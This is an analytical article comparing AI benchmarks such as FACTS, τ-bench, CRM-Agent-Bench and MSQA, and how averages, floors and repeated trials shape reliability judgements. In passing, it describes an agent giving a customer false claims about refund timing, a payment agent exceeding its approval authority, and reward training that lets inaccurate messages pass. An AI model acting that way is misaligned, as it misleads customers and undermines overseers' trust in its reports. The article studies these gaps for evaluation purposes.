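| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 1 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 73.7 | 3 |
| 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 2 |
| 4 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 10 |
| 5 | Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 | 67.7 | 6 |
| 6 | Grok 4 | 54.7 | 75.3 | 65.0 | 4 |
| 7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 8 |
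| 8 | GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 12 |
| 9 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 | 66.3 | 61.2 | 13 |
| 10 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | 65.0 | 59.9 | 11 |
| 11 | GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 | 56.2 | 9 |
| 12 | o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 | 55.5 | 5 |
| 13 | Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | 67.3 | 55.2 | 15 |
| 14 | GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 7 |
| 15 | o4-mini | 29.3 | 66.2 | 47.8 | 14 |

The same three models stay at the top, but the ranking below them changes a lot. Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking rises from 10th to 4th, while o3 falls from 5th to 12th and GPT-4.1 from 7th to 14th. The scores of the models in 11th to 14th place are too close for their order to mean much.

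Even this average lets a high score on one test offset a low score on the other. An assistant that must find the right information and then report it faithfully has to succeed at both. Multiplying the two accuracies gives a rough estimate of how often it would, if success at one is independent of success at the other. The result is 58% for Gemini 3 Pro, 45% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 27% for o3, which drops to 14th.

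Buyers can make this kind of adjustment only if they see the separate scores. VentureBeat's coverage of the launch labeled the search score "RAG Capability", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system answers from documents it has looked up. But the article's table of results left out the grounding scores. A reader building a RAG system would have seen that Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20 points on search, but not that it scored lower on grounding its answers in documents.

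### Did the pattern continue in 2026?

As of March 25, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest average on the FACTS leaderboard, 67.71, according to The Aggregate Digest. It also led on memory and search. But GPT-5.2 led on grounding, with 76.17, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the best image score of the 21 models, 46.86.

If 67.71 is the plain mean of the four tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's grounding and image scores add up to about 106, compared with 115 for Gemini 3 Pro in December. The newer model would have gained a little on memory and search but lost a combined nine points or so on grounding and images, much as its predecessor did.

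This comparison is less certain than the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The leading average in March was lower than Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8 in December, which suggests that the leaderboard or its results had changed. The top image score was the same on both dates, so the change probably didn't affect every test.

The low image scores also lower the average. A model that matched the best December result on every test would have a FACTS Score of only 70.3. Without the image test, Gemini 3 Pro's average would have been 76.4.

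### Why publish an average at all?

Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at each test separately for the fullest picture, but they also publish the average to make models easier to compare. Their results show why a single number is useful. The 15 models form 105 pairs, and one model scores higher on all four tests in only 30 of them. For the other 75, a buyer has to decide how much each test matters, and the average at least applies the same rule to every model.

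It is also more precise than its parts. Gemini 3 Pro's four scores have margins of error between 1.6 and 3.6 points. If the errors are independent, the margin for the average is:

`√(2.1² + 3.6² + 1.8² + 1.6²) / 4 ≈ 1.2 points`

Another advantage of the average is that a model can't reach the top by being good only at recalling facts. This gives some protection against developers who tune a model for one test, because an eight-point gain on that test adds only two points to the average. But a point on any test counts equally, so a developer who wants a higher FACTS Score gains most by working on whichever test is easiest to improve, even if users need something else. To guard against tuning, the suite includes private questions held by Kaggle, in addition to the 3,513 that Google DeepMind (2025) released.

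### Averages across kinds of service

τ-bench raises the same problem with types of customer service instead of sources of knowledge. In the official τ²-bench results mentioned earlier, GPT-5 passed 81.6% of retail tasks, 62.5% of airline tasks and 95.8% of telecom tasks. The mean of the three domains is 80.0%. But the benchmark has 114 tasks each for retail and telecom and only 50 for airline, so the average over all the tasks is 84.0%. Two testers could therefore report scores four points apart from the same results.

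Adding a domain can also lower the average even though the agent hasn't changed. If GPT-5 passed 25% of the banking tasks, adding them as a fourth domain would lower its average from 80% to 66%. Two averages are comparable only if they cover the same domains.

Neither average is much use to an airline, because the model that leads on other tasks may not lead on airline tasks. Another edition of The Aggregate Digest from March 25 listed a Qwen3.5 model as the leader on τ³-bench's telecom tasks (97.8%) and retail tasks (84.4%), but Claude Opus 4.5 as the leader on the airline tasks (84.0%).

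### What counts toward overall reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues also publish a single score, which averages three of their four dimensions:

`overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3`

Consistency is itself an average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency, and robustness is an average of the fault, environment and prompt metrics. Predictability is the Brier score alone, so calibration and discrimination don't count separately. The Brier score therefore makes up a third of overall reliability, while outcome consistency, which depends on whether repeated trials end the same way, makes up only a ninth.

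A buyer who mainly wants repeated success would do better with a score that measures only that. Google's Humanity's First Exam is a recent attempt at such a score for a model's answers. Kelly (2026) announced it in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* as a reliability test with 544 prompts. The score reflects how often a model gets easy questions right every time. The leading model was not one of Google's. It reached 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

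Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of overall reliability because an average can hide rare disasters. They calculate it separately:

`safety = 1 − (share of trials with a violation × average severity of those violations)`

Suppose an agent causes the most serious kind of harm in 1% of trials and breaks no rules in the rest. Its safety score is 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall reliability score from 0.80 to 0.85, even though the agent occasionally does great damage.

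Leaving safety out prevents this, but the safety score is still an average over trials. An agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity weight of 0.25, in 4% of trials also scores 0.99. A bank would probably prefer four minor violations in every hundred conversations to one disaster, but the safety score doesn't distinguish the two agents. Their separate compliance and harm severity scores do differ, at 0.96 and 0.75 for the agent with minor violations and 0.99 and 0 for the other.

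### Requiring every check to pass

CRM-Agent-Bench, in which an agent must pass every check on a task, doesn't let success on one part compensate for failure on another.

In one case, an agent processed a customer's $15.50 checkout twice. The checks on its reply, its actions and their order all passed. Only the check on the final records failed, because they showed 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Averaging the four checks would have produced a score of 75% and hidden the double charge.

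The strict rule also prevents agents from earning credit for doing nothing. On the 165 tasks that prohibit a specific action or change, agents avoided everything prohibited in 91.2% of trials, but they passed every check in only 66.8%. In 644 of the 2,640 trials, the agent avoided everything prohibited but failed at least one other check.

Because an agent must pass every check to pass a task, one with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent checks would pass the task only 77% of the time. A failure also doesn't show whether the agent missed a detail in its reply or charged the wrong account. Banerjee, Lan and Cao, who developed the benchmark, therefore report the results for each kind of check alongside the pass rate. They also report cost and speed separately. The full test cost $191 with Claude Opus 5, which ranked second, and $16 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranked first.

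The overall pass rate is still an average over tasks, so it can hide differences between types of work:

| Model | All tasks | Customer support (125 tasks) | Retail (95 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | 63.2% | 91.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.7% | 68.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 64.3% | 41.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 32.0% | 81.1% |

Muse Glimmer 30B ranks 12th of 16 overall but first in customer support. It beat Gemini 3.8 Flash there by only six tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance. Its 19-task deficit in retail is less likely to be chance. The two lowest-ranked models have the same overall score, although Nemotron is better at customer support and GPT-4.1 Nano is better at retail.

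An agent that passes every check once may still fail some of them on another run. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds but passed only 78.2% of the tasks in all three.

### A minimum for each measure

A bank may want to reject an agent that has one unacceptable weakness, even if it does well elsewhere. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September draft. Their group includes staff of the non-profit MLCommons and a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

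Each profile covers one agent as one institution has set it up, including its model, tools and access rights. The institution states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls limit it. Testers then run normal tasks and cases designed to expose failures. For example, an agent that handles payments might complete an ordinary transfer correctly but fail to ask for approval when the amount exceeds its authority.

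Testers keep the results separate and set minimum acceptable results, or *floors*, before they run the tests. An agent that misses a safety floor doesn't get a profile, even if its average task performance is high. In the payment example, if stopping at the limit was one of the floors, thousands of correct transfers couldn't make up for a failure to stop there.

Hsu and colleagues also use a minimum to rate the quality of the evidence. At Level 1, the institution describes its agent without running any tests. At Level 2, the institution tests the agent itself, and at Level 3, an independent assessor tests it. Each of the four parts of the claim gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has verified three parts but nobody has tested the controls, the overall level is 1. An average of 2.5 would make the untested controls easy to overlook.

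With floors, the difficult decision is where to set each minimum rather than how to weight the measures. A company that chooses its own floors could set them low enough for its preferred agent to pass. Adding floors also makes an agent that is good enough more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of missing each of ten floors through bad luck, and the results are independent, it has about a 40% chance of missing at least one.

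In the December FACTS results, six of the 15 models would qualify if the company looking for a document assistant required at least 60% on both grounding and search. Grok 4 and o3, ranked fourth and fifth by average score, would not. Three of the six are within the margin of error of 60% on one of the tests, so their true accuracy on it could be below 60%. The other three, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, exceed 60% on both tests by more than the margin of error, and they also have the three highest averages.

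## What does each benchmark leave untested?

A help desk agent has to change the right records and tell the customer the truth every time. Neither the main customer service tests nor Google DeepMind's FACTS suite checks all of this. The customer service tests repeat their tasks but grade little of what the agent writes. FACTS does grade what a model writes, but it uses only one answer to each question, so it doesn't measure whether the model would be accurate if asked again.

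| Benchmark | Repeated trials | Actions with lasting effects | Truth of everything said | Images | Speech | Reworded requests | Facts that change | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench text family | Yes | Yes | Required facts only | No | No | By chance | Records only | No |
| Thinkingbox | Yes | Yes | 30 of 507 tasks, in part | No | No | No | Records only | No |
| τ-Voice | Retail only | Yes | Required facts only | No | Yes | By chance | Records only | No |
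| FACTS memory | No | No | Final answer only | No | No | No | No | No |
| FACTS search | No | No | Final answer only | No | No | No | No | No |
| FACTS grounding | No | No | Against the document | No | No | No | No | No |
| FACTS images | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Only the image test checks a whole answer against the facts. The grounding judges also read the whole answer, but they compare it with a document that may be wrong. In the memory and search tests, a model that correctly names Tommy Morgan as the harmonica player can add something false about his career and still pass.

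"By chance" means the simulated customer words the request differently from trial to trial, but nobody controls or scores the difference. Thinkingbox keeps the opening message the same. In all three service tests, the agent has to look up records that its own actions can change, but the company's policy is the same in every trial. So these tests can't measure whether an agent would follow a refund rule that had recently changed.

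A "No" in the last column means the official results include no scores for other languages. Ray and colleagues state that τ-Voice is English-only.

Thinkingbox's simulated user never misremembers a detail, changes its goal or refuses to cooperate, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The people who wrote the grounding requests avoided anything that called for mathematics or logical reasoning, so they left out questions such as whether a kettle delivered on March 3 is still refundable on April 4.

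### What an accuracy of 83.8% leaves open

Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the FACTS Search questions correctly. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often it would answer the same question correctly in eight out of eight attempts. The memory test averages three grades of the same answer, so it doesn't measure consistency across attempts either.

With an average accuracy of 83.8%, the model would answer between 24% and 83.8% of the 1,884 questions correctly in all eight attempts (pass^8), or about 460 to 1,580 questions. The lower limit, 0.838⁸, applies if the model has the same chance of success on every question, and the upper limit if it always fails the same ones. The same model's lower limit is 12% on memory, 5% on grounding and 0.2% on images.

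*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 30 items under two conditions, and 83.33% of its responses were correct under each. In principle, a model with that average could be right every time on as many as 25 items or on none. Under one condition, Gemini reached the maximum, answering 25 items correctly all 12 times and the other five incorrectly every time. Under the other, it was right every time on only 23. That difference of two items could easily be chance, but the average would not have shown a larger difference either.

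Unlike the other FACTS tests, FACTS Search depends on a search engine whose results change over time. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports noticeably different results when the same query was sent to a search engine twice within a short interval, and larger differences after a week. A second run of FACTS Search would therefore test the model on somewhat different pages.

### Asking the same question again

Other researchers have put the same factual questions to models repeatedly. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied an assistant that Adobe had deployed to answer questions about product documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each and recorded whether the assistant's searches found the page known to contain the answer. In one test in *PANINI-DR* (2026), a search agent called SLEUTH answered 150 questions eight times each. In *CrossProjection* (2026),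 models answered each of 96 questions about architectural drawings twice.

| Study | Runs | Average success | Success at least once | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 10 | 61.5% | 69.4% | 50.9% |
| *PANINI-DR*, SLEUTH | 8 | 55.5% | 70.0% | at most 53% |
| *CrossProjection*, the model Terra | 2 | 47.9% | 58.3% | 37.5% |

The 53% is an upper limit calculated from the other two figures, and the true number could be much lower. Terra's percentages come from counts of individual answers. It got 46 questions right in each round but only 36 right in both, because ten of its correct answers became wrong and ten wrong ones became correct.

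After Adobe's assistant found the right page once, it had about an 83% chance of finding it in all nine other runs, which is much closer to the upper limit than to the lower limit of less than 1%. If Gemini 3 Pro repeated its successes on FACTS Search at the same rate, it would answer roughly 70% of the questions correctly every time. This is only a guess, because finding a page is a different task from answering a question, and agents vary a lot in how often they repeat a success.

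*RE-Searcher* (2025) shows how much the results of several search agents varied when they answered the same questions twice. The agents based on Qwen2.5 answered about as many questions correctly in only one run as in both runs, or more. If one of these agents answered a question correctly in one run, it therefore had about a two-thirds chance or less of being right in the other. An agent based on GPT-4o had far fewer questions with mixed results.

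Asking an agent the same question several times can also improve its answer. *PANINI-DR* reports that taking SLEUTH's most frequent answer to each question raised accuracy from 55.5% to 64.7%. A shop could use this method for questions about its products, but not for refunds, and it would cost several times as much.

The largest of these studies, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), tests memory. It examines whether models answer wrongly because they never learned a fact or because they failed to recall it. The study collected eight answers to each question from 13 models, covering 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

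The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, then either having it continue the text or asking it a question. They then asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, one might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and one in the other direction might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

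The leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11–12% when they reasoned first. A low score on a memory test can therefore reflect poor recall more than missing knowledge.

This study doesn't fill the gap in FACTS, however, because it gives a model credit for a question if more than half of the model's gradable answers are correct. A model with a five in eight chance of being right on each attempt would often get that credit, but would answer correctly eight times in a row only about 2% of the time.

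The results on wording are more reassuring. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording and more natural versions, and found no significant differences. Reversing the question did lower recall, from 82.9% of stored facts to 74% for GPT-5 without reasoning. Agents that search the web are sometimes more sensitive to rewording, as the GAIA results showed.

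A model can give the same answer eight times and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found difficult science questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer every time, for every person who ran the test. Some of this agreement came from the order of the multiple-choice options. When the researchers shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of 48 questions.

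Long reports are harder to compare because two different reports can both be true. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes a commercial research agent that received the same prompt ten times. The overlap between two reports was the number of items they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The median overlap was about 0.12 for the organizations and other entities named. For comparison, two reports that each named ten organizations, with two in common, would score 0.11. The median for the web pages cited was just over 0.01, so checking the sources in one report would reveal very little about those in another.

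### A correct refund with a false explanation

Suppose an agent refunds Dana's $40 to the right card and correctly gives the 30-day deadline, but also falsely tells her that the money will arrive within an hour and that a replacement kettle comes with a ten-year guarantee. The trial would still pass, because the answer key for Dana's task covers only the records and the deadline.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in Thinkingbox. Thirty tasks include a check on the final message, 15 for the hotel chain and 15 for the bank's internal support desk, but none of the 98 retail tasks does. The checks cover only particular requirements, such as not revealing a hotel's confidential classification, so an agent could meet that requirement and still quote the wrong price.

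Leaving the other messages ungraded is a reasonable way to keep judge models' errors out of the main score, given how often a judge model approved service conversations that had failed the database check.

The omission matters more when developers train models on the same checks. Li and colleagues used Thinkingbox's grades as rewards in training, and Qwen3.8-27B's mean success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. If a training task is graded only on the records, an inaccurate final message does not lower the model's reward. A developer could therefore raise the success rate without making the agent's explanations more accurate.

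Many trials with correct records failed the wider checks in *Beyond Task Completion* and EVA-Bench, so the problem seems to be common. EVA-Bench comes closest to covering both gaps because it also repeats each call five times.

### Changing facts, video and knowledge bases

Cheng and colleagues name three areas that FACTS doesn't cover: fast-changing information, video, and answers that depend on calls to a knowledge base.

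The memory test and the search test both deliberately exclude changing facts. Questions in the memory test must have a permanent answer or specify a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" For the search test, three people had to agree that the answer was unlikely to change within five years. This keeps the answer key valid, but it removes many of the questions for which people most need a search engine, such as whether a kettle is in stock or what it costs today.

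*FreshLLMs*, a 2023 paper, introduced FreshQA, a test that includes questions whose answers change over time. Someone has to keep its answer key up to date, and scores from different months aren't strictly comparable.

Video adds information about the order and timing of events. If Dana films her kettle switching itself off, the agent has to notice whether the light goes out before or after the water boils. A high score on a benchmark of still photographs is weak evidence that the agent can do this.

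The service tests partly cover knowledge bases, since agents must search documents in τ³-bench's banking tasks. However, the grades don't show whether everything the agent said about those documents was true.

Adobe's assistant provides more direct evidence. Gupta and colleagues compared every pair of its answers to the same question, and a judge model found a difference in meaning in 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs (24%). They traced each of these differing pairs back to the first step where the two runs diverged, and in 43.9% of them that step was a difference in how the assistant searched. For example, when a user asked about a product's administrative reports, the assistant started with four searches in one run and three in another.

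Better searching wouldn't remove all the disagreements. In 185 pairs, only about 0.6% of the total, the two answers directly contradicted each other even though the runs had followed the same steps and retrieved the same material. But a customer who received one of these answers couldn't know that another customer had been told the opposite.

### Questions in eleven languages

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested factual knowledge in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions from local sources about subjects such as history, customs and idioms, instead of translating questions from English. Each of 21 models answered every question five times without tools. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions.

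| Model | English | French | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | All 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.9 | 79.7 | 56.8 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 48.0 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1 | 67.8 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 35.5 | 52.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.4 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 42.0 | 49.0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Opus 4.6 in French but much lower in Chinese and Thai. Much of the drop may come from Opus 4.7 declining to answer more often. Across all languages, it declined 38.8% of the questions, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6, and gave fewer wrong answers (21.7% versus 34.1%).

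Scores in different columns aren't directly comparable because each language has its own questions. The Japanese set, for example, has more difficult questions about history and beliefs. Comparing models within a column is fairer, although the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also the top-scoring model.

Language alone doesn't explain the low scores. In one comparison, translating the questions into English raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.5, and using web search with the original questions raised it to 25.9. Chen and colleagues found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so an agent that searches only English pages would miss most of the answers.

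The MSQA study also sampled up to 32 answers to each question and compared the best with the worst. The gap was wide, which means models often answered the same question correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. But MSQA tests cultural knowledge, not customer service, so a Thai score doesn't show whether an agent would handle a Thai-speaking customer's refund correctly or follow the shop's policy in Thai.

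### Do scores predict results with real customers?

Researchers could test whether benchmark rankings hold in real use by ranking several agents by score, giving them similar requests from real customers, and comparing the two rankings. The studies in which people played τ-bench customers are a partial substitute, but those participants were following instructions and had no money at stake.

Gupta and colleagues tested a deployed system, but they graded it on prepared questions and didn't measure whether customers solved their problems. Their results do show how a single score can miss differences that customers would notice. They compared the assistant with a simpler version that searches once and then answers:

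| | Simple version | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right page | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| Correctness | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Claims supported by the documents | 95.7% | 82.9% |
| Completeness | 74.4% | 97.0% |

A test of search alone would rate the two as equal, even though the agent's answers covered much more of what people had asked and contained more unsupported claims. A judge model assigned the grades in the last three rows, and the researchers didn't check them against human grades, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

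Conditions on a live service may also be harder. Ray and colleagues point out that τ-Voice's simulated caller has a perfect memory and more patience than a real one, and that the agent's tools respond instantly. A real caller may hang up while the agent waits for a slow database.

The mix of requests can matter even more. Li and colleagues don't claim that the mix of tasks in Thinkingbox is typical of any company. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.6% of the retail trials, 8.3% of the car insurance trials and 32.1% overall. If four fifths of a company's requests were like the retail tasks and the rest like the insurance tasks, the model's expected success rate would be about 57%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 20%.
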